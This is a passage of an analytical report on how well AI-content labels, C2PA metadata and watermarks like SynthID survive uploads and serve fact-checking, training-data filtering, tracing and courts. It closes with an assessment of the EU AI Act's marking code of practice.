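Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran its first audit in October 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, correctly labelling 55%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app generator but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own tools.

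In some of these failures, the platform may have read the signal but not shown it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. The Washington Post's test of one video that same month couldn't rule this out either.

In March 2026, Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved. The results also depended on the tool that made the content and the device Indicator used to upload it.

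LinkedIn and Pinterest each scored 67%, and whether they recognised a particular file depended largely on which company it came from. According to IPTC, LinkedIn recognised everything from Google and OpenAI but missed Meta's content, while Pinterest recognised content from OpenAI and Meta but not from Google. If each company supplied about a third of the test files, recognising two companies out of three gives 67%.

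IPTC explains that generators and platforms used different signals. Meta's generator added only the unsigned Digital Source Type field, not Content Credentials, and LinkedIn apparently ignored that field. Instagram apparently checked the field but ignored Content Credentials. Pinterest checked both, but its software couldn't interpret Google's more complex manifests. IPTC recommends that generators put the information in both the field and Content Credentials, which would help with LinkedIn and Instagram but not with Pinterest.

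### Checking the files before and after upload

For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues generated 17 photorealistic images and videos with ten AI tools and checked every file with public tools before posting it. Fifteen files carried a machine-readable signal. The other two, both from the generator Luma, had only a visible watermark. The researchers posted the files on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube on 21 September 2026 and looked for labels 24 hours later.

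The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Luma's files account for five of the 23 misses. The other 18 uploads had a signal when they left the researchers' computer, so a failure to mark the content can't explain those misses. For example, an image from ChatGPT carried both a valid manifest and a SynthID watermark. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok didn't, even though TikTok says it checks C2PA metadata and did label images with manifests from Gemini and Grok.

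The table compares the results with Indicator's second audit.

| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images only) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8, videos only) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |

Instagram has probably improved, but the two tests used different AI tools, and 17 files is a small sample. Six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Without those six, its labeling rate would be 47%.

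Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded copies of the posts where they could. Most of the original signals seemed to be gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still find some. This suggests that SynthID watermarks survived the upload when metadata didn't, although only four test files had one. Two of those four, the ChatGPT image and one from Runway, got no label on TikTok. If their watermarks survived there, TikTok had a usable signal and either didn't read it or didn't show the result.

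None of the four platforms names SynthID among its detection methods, though Instagram refers broadly to industry-standard signals. X names no methods. TikTok was better at passing information on, because it consistently added its own signed metadata to content it had labelled. Another platform could then read the label if someone reposted the file.

### Labels on real users' posts

Test files usually come straight from the generator, but ordinary posts may have passed through editing apps and other platforms first, or come from tools that add no signal. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined 500 public posts by hand. In the posts they found by searching for keywords such as "war" and "police", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that could pass as authentic. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's AI label. Where view counts were available, the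 deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views.

This figure is lower than the 61% for test uploads, but the gap doesn't show how many signals were lost, because nobody knows how many of the 43 posts ever had one. The researchers counted content as generated or manipulated only if they could see clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

A label on a post doesn't show that the platform read a signal. In a larger set of 10,722 posts, creators themselves had added about 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and TikTok. Instagram and YouTube also each labelled a Luma file that had no machine-readable signal, so they may have used a classifier or recognised the visible watermark.

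### One picture, many detectors

Fact-checkers don't have to rely on a platform's label if the provider offers a public detector. In August 2026, as laws in California and the EU began to require such tools, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for them at 13 companies. These included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and smaller specialists such as ElevenLabs, which generates speech. Seven of the 13 did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. The investigators ran 243 tests, and only one company's detector recognised every image from that company's own generator.

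Ordinary processing causes some failures. According to EBU Spotlight (2026), a guide for fact-checkers from the European Broadcasting Union, a Reuters analysis in July found that Meta's detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the watermark. The guide also reports that Google's detector missed a Google AI image in a photo taken of a screen.

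A fact-checker who doesn't know which tool made a picture may have to try every company's detector, each with its own restrictions. TikTok's accepts images of up to 20 megabytes, and Meta's accepts videos of up to 50. A newsroom protecting a source may also be unwilling to send unpublished material to a dozen companies.

A single negative result is also weak evidence. Suppose that a picture has a 50% chance of being AI-generated, that any AI picture is equally likely to come from each of ten providers, and that each provider's detector finds 90% of its own images and never flags a real one. A negative result from one detector would lower the chance that the picture is AI-generated only to 48%. Negative results from all ten would lower it to 9%. If three of the ten providers had no detector, the fact-checker could run only seven checks, and seven negative results would still leave a 27% chance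 that the picture is AI-generated.

False alarms also add up, and ten independent detectors with a false positive rate of 0.1% each would flag about 1% of real photographs.

WITNESS does not appear to have published its own account of the August test, but two of its staff, Castellanos and Santos (2026), write in *Do We Need a Right to Reality?* that most content still carries no provenance information and that the people who most need reliable detection can't get it. WITNESS's response includes a service that connects journalists and fact-checkers with forensics experts, who can examine a suspicious file without relying on a provenance signal.

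### Shared detectors

Any C2PA validator can read any company's manifests, but platforms usually strip them before a fact-checker sees the file. A shared watermark detector works only if several companies use the same watermark or give one service access to their separate detectors.

Google's SynthID Detector takes the first approach, checking images, video and audio for a watermark that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao all use. If four of the ten providers in the earlier example shared such a detector, a full search would take seven checks instead of ten. A negative result from the shared detector would lower the chance that the picture was AI-generated from 50% to 39%, more than a negative result from one company's detector could.

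Rijo reports a warning on the tool's front page that it is "not a general AI detector". For example, it can't recognise content from Meta's generators, which use a different watermark called Content Seal. Google also limits how many files people can check each day and bans bulk checking by software. Those rules are reasonable for someone checking one suspicious picture, but they make the website useless for screening a social media feed.

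Organisations with more files can use automated services. IT Brief New Zealand reports that Google is offering one to trusted partners first, for tasks such as sorting feeds, fact-checking and preventing insurance fraud. It is meant to identify media from Google's models and other widely used systems. OpenAI has offered an automated service since July, but it checks only for signals from OpenAI's own tools.

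### Why platforms are cautious

Platforms do label a great deal of content. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that people saw the company's "AI info" label on more than 360 million items on Facebook and more than 330 million on Instagram during 29 days in October 2024. Meta doesn't report how much AI content went unlabelled, so these totals are consistent with Indicator's low success rates.

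Few people appear to look for more detail. In the same figures, Instagram users saw the label more than a trillion times and clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, or roughly six actions per 100,000 views. Information in a description that viewers have to open probably reaches very few of them.

Meta has also had trouble labelling real photographs. In September 2024 it announced a change so its label would penalise photographers less for adjusting a real photo with an AI feature in Lightroom or Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Better detection wouldn't have solved this problem, because those photographers had used AI.

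Platforms that use classifiers as well as provenance signals risk labeling real images as AI-generated. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez tested five AI detection tools for *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (2026) and found that, taken together, the tools called real images AI-generated 13% of the time. The worst did so 40% of the time. Suppose 10% of a platform's uploads are AI-generated and a classifier finds 90% of those but also flags 13% of real images. About 57% of its labels would then be on real images. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share would be about 1%. The platforms' own classifiers may be much better than the tools in this test, but the companies publish too little for outsiders to tell.

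Under rules announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026), YouTube labels a video when its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use, but the creator can change that label if it is wrong. The label is permanent if C2PA metadata identifies the video as fully AI-generated or if YouTube's own tools made it. Letting creators change labels protects people whose real footage is mislabeled, but someone who strips the metadata from a deceptive video may also be able to remove its label.

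Elsewhere, creators have had fewer ways to correct mistakes. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) studied the policies of 40 platforms in 2025 and found that only two, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered appeals for human-made content mislabelled as AI.

Meta is attaching penalties to its detection results. From December, Instagram will stop recommending realistic AI content that its creator hasn't labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Facebook is doing the same and will restrict the whole profile or page of repeat offenders (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). Both let creators request a review, and Instagram acknowledges that its systems "may not always get this right". A photographer whose work is wrongly flagged can now lose their audience as well as have a misleading label put on the work.

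These penalties should encourage honest creators to disclose their use of AI, but they also give others a reason to remove provenance signals before uploading. Removing the signals would be harder if the platform read watermarks as well as metadata, at least for content from generators whose watermarks it can detect.

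## How much survival is enough for accountability?

How much survival is enough depends on how the signal will be used. A researcher estimating how much of the web is AI-made can use a watermark that survives only half the time, as long as they know that rate. A prosecutor linking one image to one account needs an almost error-free reading. For most everyday uses, the best image watermarks already survive well enough, and accountability fails more often because generators add no signal or nobody checks for one. Survival matters more for deliberate misuse, because the people responsible have the most reason to remove the signal.

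### What share of alerts is correct

Suppose a platform checks a million uploads with a detector that has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. If $\pi$ is the share of uploads that carry the watermark, the share of alerts that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}} .$$

| Share of uploads marked | Marked uploads flagged | Unmarked uploads flagged | Correct alerts |
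|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95,000 | 900 | 99% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |

Every row uses the same detector. When 0.01% of uploads are marked, a watermark that always survived would add only five correct alerts and raise the share of alerts that are correct from 8.7% to 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 49%. Anyone searching for rare content therefore needs a stricter threshold, even if it misses more marked items, or a second check on everything the detector flags.

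Safety work often involves rare content. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, notes that only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. The output of one company's generator in one disinformation campaign would be a far smaller share of the content a platform handles.

An alert is more likely to be correct when there was already reason to suspect the picture. If other evidence makes it 50% likely that the picture carries a particular watermark, an alert from the same detector raises the probability to 99.9%. A detector that makes too many mistakes to screen a whole platform can therefore still be very useful to a fact-checker.

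These figures cover only the detector's own errors, and the product built around it can add more. In July, Schenk (2026) reported in *Warning* that Google's Gemini chatbot seemed to mix up SynthID results when someone checked several files in one chat. It apparently kept returning the result for the first file, which produced both false positives and false negatives. The fault was later reported as resolved. In January, The Intercept (2026) also received inconsistent answers from Gemini about a doctored photograph that the White House had posted on X.

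### Why better survival alone adds little

A watermark can help only if the generator's provider uses one, the particular file receives it, it survives, and someone reads it. If $p$ is the share of AI content that comes from providers that mark their output, $m$ the share of that output they actually mark, $s$ the share of marks that survive and $r$ the share of surviving marks that someone reads, then

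$$\text{coverage}=p\,m\,s\,r .$$

Multiplying the assumed values of 0.6, 0.9, 0.95 (the watermark's survival rate) and 0.5 (the share of surviving marks that are read) gives coverage of about 26%. If every watermark survived, coverage would rise to 27%. If survival stayed at 0.95 but every surviving mark were read, coverage would rise to 51%.

Detection can improve without any change to the watermark. According to a March 2026 copy of Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the SynthID check in Gemini recognised only content from Google's own models. Other companies have since adopted SynthID, so one check can now cover several generators.

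The values also differ greatly between kinds of content. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim report in the same series as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Users of these generators can leave out the watermark, so coverage may be close to zero for some of the most harmful content, however well commercial watermarks survive.

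### Estimating how much content is AI-made

Bengio and colleagues say that watermarks, metadata and other detection methods help researchers track the spread of AI content and study its effects. For this purpose, researchers only need to detect AI content, and they can tolerate many misses.

The largest recent estimate for web text relied on a classifier instead of provenance signals. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the classifier Pangram and found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten of 10,000 random webpages collected in July 2026. The share was 35% among pages published since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. Pangram can mistake human writing for AI writing, but it flagged only about 1% of pages on .edu and .gov sites.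 Even if all those flags were wrong, its false positive rate on such pages would be no more than about 1%, although it could be higher on other kinds of writing.

A watermark detector could produce a similar estimate even if it missed far more AI-written pages than a platform would want. In a sample of 10,000 pages, 10% of them AI-written, a perfect detector would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. A detector that found only 26% of the AI-written pages would have a margin of about 1.2 points after the researcher scaled up the result to account for the missed pages.

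Using the wrong coverage figure is the bigger danger. If the detector really found 20% of AI pages but the researcher assumed 26%, the estimate would be about 8% instead of 10%, and a larger sample wouldn't correct it. Changes in coverage over time can be just as misleading. If a platform stopped stripping metadata, a count based on manifests would rise even if people were posting no more AI content.

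### Keeping AI content out of training data

AI developers may want to exclude AI-generated material from the web data they collect to train new models. Gowal and colleagues expect watermark decoders to be used at large scale for several purposes, including creating training data.

A developer filtering AI content out of training data can usually discard anything doubtful, so it can use a lower detection threshold than a platform that labels people's posts. Wrongly discarding one genuine page in a hundred does little harm if billions are available. Missing AI content is the more serious error, but a filter that catches half of it is still better than none. The developer also doesn't need the payload.

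Coverage limits how much AI-written text such a filter can remove. If 35% of newly published pages are AI-written and the filter finds 26% of those, the filtered collection is still 29% AI-written. A developer with access to every detector could raise the reading rate $r$ to 100%, which would lower that share to 21% if the other assumed values stayed the same. In practice, companies restrict access to their text detectors, and text watermarks survive editing much less often than the 95% assumed here.

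Most people who post AI content have no reason to hide it from a training filter. Some will remove the signal anyway to hide their use of AI from readers, employers or search engines.

### Labelling content for viewers

To label a picture, a platform only needs to detect a signal that AI was used, at least if the label makes no claim about how much of the picture AI changed. A missed signal can leave viewers deceived, but a false positive can damage an honest photographer's reputation and, now that some platforms penalise undisclosed AI content, lose them their audience too. A platform that attaches penalties to its labels should therefore treat false positives as the worse error.

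Labels have a limited effect even when they appear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which warning labels raised participants' accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. If viewers in general behave like those participants, and labels reach 26% of AI videos, viewers would identify 13.5% of AI videos overall. An indestructible watermark would raise that figure only to 13.6%, while labelling every AI video would raise it to 21.6%. Label design may therefore matter more than a small improvement in survival.

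Knowing that something is AI-generated also doesn't always prevent harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that labels have not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that material such as child sexual abuse imagery is harmful even when everyone knows it is synthetic. For that material, finding out who made it is more useful than labelling it.

### Tracing harmful output to a provider or an account

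Bengio and colleagues want investigators to be able to identify the source of AI content that causes harm. *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, also describes watermark detectors as useful to AI developers for tracking where content came from.

Tracing an image to a provider takes little information. If only one company uses a watermark, detecting it is enough. If several companies share one, as with SynthID, the detector also has to read a few bits that identify the company. If the image is harmful, the provider can then look for a weakness in its safeguards that allowed it.

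Tracing an image to an account is much harder. Gowal and colleagues point out that if every user has an identifier, the decoder must distinguish as many identifiers as there are users. Suppose a provider with a billion accounts compares the bits read from an image with every account's code. If each wrong account had a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the search would return about a thousand wrong accounts.

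The code doesn't have to be read perfectly, however. Suppose codes are random and 136 bits long, and the provider accepts an account only if at least 109 bits match. If each bit of a wrong code independently has a 50% chance of matching, the probability of matching even one innocent account among a billion is below 0.1%. The image could therefore still lead to the right account with up to 27 bits wrong, about a fifth of the code. Gowal and colleagues suggest giving no answer when more than one code fits.

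Investigators can accept many misses in return for this accuracy. If the payload is readable in only 30% of cases, they can still trace 30% of the images. But a wrong match could lead police to an innocent person. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which someone else may have been using, and a forged watermark can point to an account unrelated to the image.

### Evidence in court and authentic footage

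A court has to decide about one particular file, so a watermark's average survival rate helps little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers' concern that deepfakes could make court evidence less reliable. The strongest provenance evidence would be a trustworthy signed manifest that matches the exact file, or a readable payload that the provider's records confirm.

Few US federal judges have dealt with a deepfake challenge. According to Starling Lab (2026), a research centre that works on digital evidence, more than 900 judges answered a survey sent out in January 2026, and 98% had never had such a challenge in their court. Fifteen had, and only five of those thought rule changes should be considered. The survey can't show how many fakes went unnoticed, because nobody challenges a fake they don't suspect.

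The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* describes a rise in fabricated evidence and says that even basic filtering can defeat current detection technology. It also raises concerns about documents that courts handle administratively, such as applications for aid and settlements of children's claims, because there may be no opponent to question a fake.

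A speaker quoted by Starling Lab argues that courts shouldn't make evidence harder to authenticate, partly because it is unclear what that would prevent. The low adoption of Content Credentials supports this view, because a rule requiring them would exclude far more genuine photographs than fakes.

People with authentic footage, unlike people with fakes, want the signal to survive. The most serious error is accepting a fake as real, and detecting a watermark isn't enough to prevent it. A viewer needs the signed record and has to trust the device that made it. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera can't provide high-confidence provenance, and that cameras need secure hardware for signing. Since version 2.3, C2PA's specification has let signing certificates indicate how secure the device is.

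A photographer who keeps the original file can give it to a newsroom or a court, so investigators may not need the provenance record to survive every upload. Ordinary viewers usually see only the copy on a platform, so losing the metadata is still a serious problem for them.

### The uses compared

The survival levels in the last column are judgements based on the evidence and arithmetic above.

| Use | Most costly error | What has to survive | Reason to remove it | How much survival is enough |
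|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating the AI share | Wrong assumption about error rates or coverage | Detection | Usually none | Even 50%, if the rate is known and stable |
| Filtering training data | Missing AI content | Detection | Usually none | Any substantial share helps |
| Labelling for viewers | Labelling real content as AI, if penalties follow | Detection | Some, especially if labels reduce reach | About 95% after ordinary processing |
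| Tracing to a provider | Blaming the wrong provider | Detection, plus a few bits if providers share a watermark | Strong for offenders | Any share helps, but it has to survive attacks |
| Tracing to an account | Blaming an innocent user | Most or all of the payload | Strong for offenders | Many misses are acceptable, but hardly any wrong matches |
| Proving origin in court | Accepting a false or forged origin | A manifest matching the file, or a payload confirmed by records | Strong for a party presenting a fake | The signal in the disputed file has to be intact |
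| Authenticating footage | Accepting a fake as real | The full signed manifest | None for the owner, but some for opponents | The original has to keep it, and copies too if viewers are to check them |

### Who removes the signal

An average survival rate gives equal weight to every marked item, but accountability often concerns a very small share of them. Suppose 99% of marked images belong to people who have no reason to remove the watermark, and it survives on 98% of those. The other 1% belong to people who attack it, and it survives on 20%. The average is

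$$0.99\times0.98+0.01\times0.20=97.2\% .$$

A company could truthfully advertise a 97% survival rate for a watermark that fails on four out of five images whose makers try to remove it. If the company raised survival under attack from 20% to 60%, the overall rate would rise only to 97.6%. Companies that promote watermarks as a defence against misuse should therefore report survival under attack separately.

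People who attack watermarks are also more likely to choose a generator that doesn't add one. For their images, the share from providers that mark their images might be 0.3 instead of 0.6, and survival 0.2 instead of 0.95. With the other assumed values unchanged, coverage is about 3%. Raising survival to 0.95 would increase coverage to 13%, but watermarks would have to resist deliberate removal as well as ordinary processing.

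The usual reply is that many offenders are careless. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says that technical measures can be reliable against "less sophisticated adversaries" and can reduce harm at scale. A watermark that takes some effort to remove catches or discourages people who won't make that effort.

How much this helps depends on what share of the marked images used for harm come from careless offenders. Suppose the watermark survives on 95% of careless offenders' images and 20% of careful offenders' images. If careless offenders produce 70% of the images, about 73% of the total remain detectable. If they produce only 20%, 35% remain detectable. The true share is unknown, and it could fall as offenders learn that watermarks can expose them.

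Friction also helps more against some harms than others. Halving the number of fake receipts would save insurers a lot of money, but blocking half of the attempts to publish intimate deepfakes of one person might not protect that person, because a single successful attempt can be enough to harm them.

### What has exposed real cases

Invisible watermarks have helped fact-checkers expose fakes that were spreading quickly. On 3 January 2026, a synthetic image appeared to show the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro being escorted to a plane. According to EBU Spotlight's *Dispatch*, broadcasters in its network used SynthID to debunk the picture hours before the White House released a real photograph of Maduro in custody. They also found visual errors, such as impossible features on the aircraft. In July, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), Snopes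 found a SynthID watermark in the hoax hospital picture of Senator Mitch McConnell. In both cases the watermark showed that the image was AI-made, which was what the fact-checkers needed to know, but it didn't identify who made it.

Some people have left even visible watermarks in place. Police in Cicero, New York, arrested a man who had allegedly sent them an AI-altered photo to support a claim for damage to his car. The photo still had a Meta AI watermark, according to *Man Accused of Using AI to Try to Scam N.Y. Police Department* (2026). In a rental dispute in Hubei, China, a plaintiff's representative submitted fabricated photographs with visible AI watermarks, and the judge noticed the forgery (OECD, *AI-Generated Evidence Submitted in Chinese Court Case*, 2025).

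These two cases support the friction argument. Someone who doesn't crop out a visible mark probably won't remove an invisible one either. But neither case required tracing, because the police and the judge already knew who had submitted the pictures. The Cicero police also had other evidence, since they found no damage to the car and had camera footage of the patrol car the man blamed.

Other fakes came to light without a provenance signal. In a California housing dispute, a judge spotted a deepfake video because the face and voice seemed unnatural, according to the OECD's *AI Deepfake Evidence Submitted in California Court Leads to Case Dismissal* (2025). In Florida, police investigating an alleged assault found an AI-generated picture in a deleted folder, dated several days before the supposed attack, according to Gadget Review's *AI Image Lands Woman in Jail for Fake Sex Assault Claim*.

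The best evidence on tracing comes from two arrests in 2026 under the Take It Down Act. According to the US Department of Justice, the act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent. One suspect allegedly posted 113 albums showing about 50 women, and the material received nearly a million views. Tech Newsday's *FBI arrests two men in major crackdown on AI deepfake porn* (2026) says investigators appear to have identified the two men from account records, IP addresses, social media activity and public information. According to FindLaw, one of them had reused similar usernames and put an email address linked to the uploads on an Instagram account in his own name. The FBI also matched an IP address to the town where he had gone to high school.

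None of these cases involved an account identifier recovered from a watermark. Providers and police may have used such identifiers without saying so, and account-level marking may still be too uncommon to have produced public cases. For now, the evidence that watermarks expose fakes is much better than the evidence that they identify offenders. The arrests also show that careless offenders leave other traces, so it isn't clear how many more of them an account identifier would catch.

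### The privacy cost of account-level tracing

A provider that wants to trace harmful images to accounts has to mark everyone's images, because it can't know in advance which ones will cause harm. Google marks about 17 billion new items a month. If each carried an account identifier and investigators needed to trace 10,000 a month, Google would make about 1.7 million items traceable for every one investigators needed to trace.

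Account identifiers can expose people who publish anonymously. If the same number appears in every picture from one account, anyone who can read the payload can link an anonymous political cartoon to holiday pictures posted under the artist's real name. A government could also require the provider to reveal who owns the account. A dissident could reasonably remove the watermark as a precaution, so a provider can't treat every removal as a sign of wrongdoing.

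Records create similar risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that keeping logs of AI output raises privacy concerns, because the logs record how people use the systems. Bengio and colleagues write that techniques for tracking AI models could also allow surveillance of legitimate research and other lawful activity if applied too broadly. Manifests can reveal personal details too. Unlike a log on the provider's servers, a manifest travels with the file, so the provider can't control who reads it or delete it later.

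A provider can reduce the risk by giving each image its own random identifier and keeping the list linking identifiers to accounts private. Outsiders then can't tell that two pictures came from the same account. At 17 billion items a month, 38 bits are enough to give every item in a year a different identifier, although a longer identifier would reduce the harm from reading errors. The provider could delete the list after a fixed period and require a court order before using it. Someone could still steal the list, or a government could demand it.

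A watermark that identifies only the provider intrudes much less on users' privacy than one that identifies the account, and it is enough for labelling, filtering and estimating how much content is AI-made. Investigators can also use it to work out which company to ask for records, and the Take It Down Act arrests suggest that ordinary records can be enough to identify a suspect. Account-level marking would be easier to justify for high-risk services, such as tools that clone real people's voices, than for every generated picture.

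## Do laws and industry promises match the evidence?

Laws and industry promises only partly match the evidence. The EU's rules set realistic expectations for how well good image watermarks survive ordinary processing, but they also call for text watermarks to withstand paraphrasing, which often defeats them. The rules set no minimum detection rate for providers. California's law describes nearly permanent marks, which nobody knows how to make. Industry claims mostly hold for everyday handling of images but fail when someone tries to remove the signal.

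### What the EU requires of AI companies

The main rule, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, requires providers to ensure that AI-generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their technical solutions must also be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art.

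Signing the European Commission's June 2026 code of practice is voluntary, but complying with the law is mandatory. Signatories must carry out the measures that the code introduces with "will", while those introduced with "encouraged" or "may" are optional.

Signatories generally need to mark content with both signed metadata and a watermark. One layer of marking is enough for plain text and for physical products that keep their output in a closed environment. A signatory can also use a single technique for other content if it can prove the technique meets all the requirements by itself.

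Several measures concern what happens to marks after they are added. Where feasible, an AI tool has to keep the metadata on a picture that a user gives it to edit. Signatories have to forbid users to strip metadata deliberately, and they can't offer tools for getting round the marks. For open-source models, mentioning this good practice in the documentation is enough. A company that replaces its detector has to make sure the new one still recognises older content. Anyone who checks a file can also ask for a digitally signed result that includes a hash of the file, which could be useful in court.

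The code requires a watermark in text longer than 200 tokens, although it states that the watermark may be less reliable at this length than in very long text. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that the threshold was based on writing quality, because watermarking harms only very short texts. She also said that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The threshold therefore doesn't mean that detection becomes reliable at 200 tokens. In published tests, detectors identified between 39% and about 80% of unedited watermarked prose of that length.

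Under the code, marks have to withstand many ordinary changes. For pictures, these include recompression, screenshots, cropping and rotation; for sound, pitch shifting and time stretching; and for text, word substitution, paraphrasing and "translation cycles" (back-translation). The code also covers copying through the analogue hole, such as by printing and scanning, recording a loudspeaker or filming a screen. Detection has to work even if someone blurs the faces in a picture for privacy before submitting it.

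The code's requirement applies to all the marks on a file together, so an image that loses its manifest in a screenshot can still pass if its watermark remains detectable. This makes the requirement realistic for images with a good watermark. It is furthest from the evidence for plain text, where the watermark is the only mark and has to survive paraphrasing. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection of OpenAI's text watermark to 17%.

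### What the code says about deliberate attacks

The code's general rule on robustness covers both ordinary processing and attacks. Its detailed wording requires signatories to ensure that their marks "are robust" to ordinary processing, but only that robustness to attacks "is assessed". The provider decides which attacks are plausible enough to test.

The provider then measures whether its system can verify a mark's integrity, meaning whether someone has tampered with the mark or changed it to misstate the content's origin. This is a sensible test for forged or altered marks but a poor one for removal, because a picture whose watermark has been removed has no mark to verify. The code also tells providers to measure the same error rates for attacked content as for undamaged content, which would reveal successful removals, so an authority could still ask a provider how often its detector misses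 attacked images.

Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) criticises the code for paying too little attention to malicious users. For example, it objects that the code makes image, audio and video detectors free and public by default, although a widely available detector is easier to evade. The code reserves restricted access mainly for text detectors.

This objection is only partly convincing. Attackers who can query a detector have an advantage, but the University of Waterloo's attack on image watermarks didn't need one. Closing the detectors wouldn't weaken that attack and would take a useful tool away from journalists. The code's suggestion of rate limits is a reasonable compromise.

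The other objection is that the code makes forensic detection, the use of AI-content classifiers, optional. Verfassungsblog points out that detection may be the only remedy when someone strips the marks or uses a generator that never added any, and that large AI companies know their own models well enough to help build the tools. That is a good reason to require their help, but a weaker one for labelling people's posts based on the results, because current tools often mistake real photographs for AI images.

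### A robustness rule without a number

The code repeatedly limits its demands "to the extent technically feasible", so an authority has to decide what is feasible before it can decide whether a provider has failed. On a lenient reading, a text watermark that disappears after paraphrasing complies if everyone else's disappears too. On a stricter reading, the state of the art means the best method available, and a provider with a mediocre watermark breaks the rule once a better one exists. The difference could be large, since detection ranged from 4% to 98% in Google's test of eight image watermarks under the harshest combined changes.

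The code gives no figure that can be compared with the evidence. It requires providers to demonstrate "low error rates" but sets no threshold. According to the code, there is no quantitative metric for effectiveness, which covers whether people can understand a detector's results.

Until authorities recognise common benchmarks, providers test their marks against internal benchmarks and industry practice. Involving independent experts is optional. The tests should reflect real use, but that still leaves providers much choice. In Google's test, the detection rate for the WAM watermark was 91% across all changes at random strength and 56% under the harshest combinations. A company could truthfully report either figure for the same watermark at the same false positive rate.

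A numerical rule for images would be fairly easy to write. For example, it could require a detector to find at least 95% of marked images after a screenshot, with a false positive rate of no more than 0.1%. To show this with 95% confidence, a provider could test 300 marked screenshots and miss no more than eight, then test about 3,000 unmarked ones without a single false alarm. Choosing a fair figure for text would be harder, because detection depends heavily on the text's length and subject. Any figure would also need regular revision, or it would soon become too easy for providers to meet.

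The testing rules became looser during drafting. According to Google's response to the second draft, available in the German parliament's lobby register, that draft would have let a company use a single layer of marking only on the basis of "independently verified benchmarks". The final code accepts documented internal testing until recognised benchmarks exist.

Google had asked for much bigger changes. It wanted one layer of marking instead of two, detectors that report only "Detected" or "Not Detected", and the measures on testing and monitoring removed or at least made optional. It objected that the draft ignored the "current nascency of marking technologies". This assessment is notable because Google's own image watermark has the best published results for ordinary processing. The final code kept two layers, free detectors and mandatory tests, and Google still signed it.

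Outsiders may not learn how well the marks perform in these tests. The code commits companies to reporting on performance but doesn't explicitly require them to publish the results. Authorities can request a signatory's compliance documents and access to its marking and detection systems, subject to rules that protect trade secrets.

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) argues that watermarking will remain inadequate for accountability without enforceable requirements and independent verification. It proposes technical standards, audits and enforcement. The EU can now enforce its rule, but it has no agreed performance standard for judging compliance.

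### Dates, signatories and enforcement

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to AI systems that reached the EU market on or after that date. Providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply under the Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026), most of the chatbots and image generators that people used in the summer of 2026 were older systems. Many companies started marking before the deadline, and nearly all the files in the upload test of September 2026 already carried a machine-readable signal.

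By 2 February 2027, signatories also have to make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a standard interface that passes a file to the right detectors, or a signpost, which is a publicly readable mark in the content that identifies which detector to use. They can also run a shared detector that other signatories are free to join, or find another solution that works about as well.

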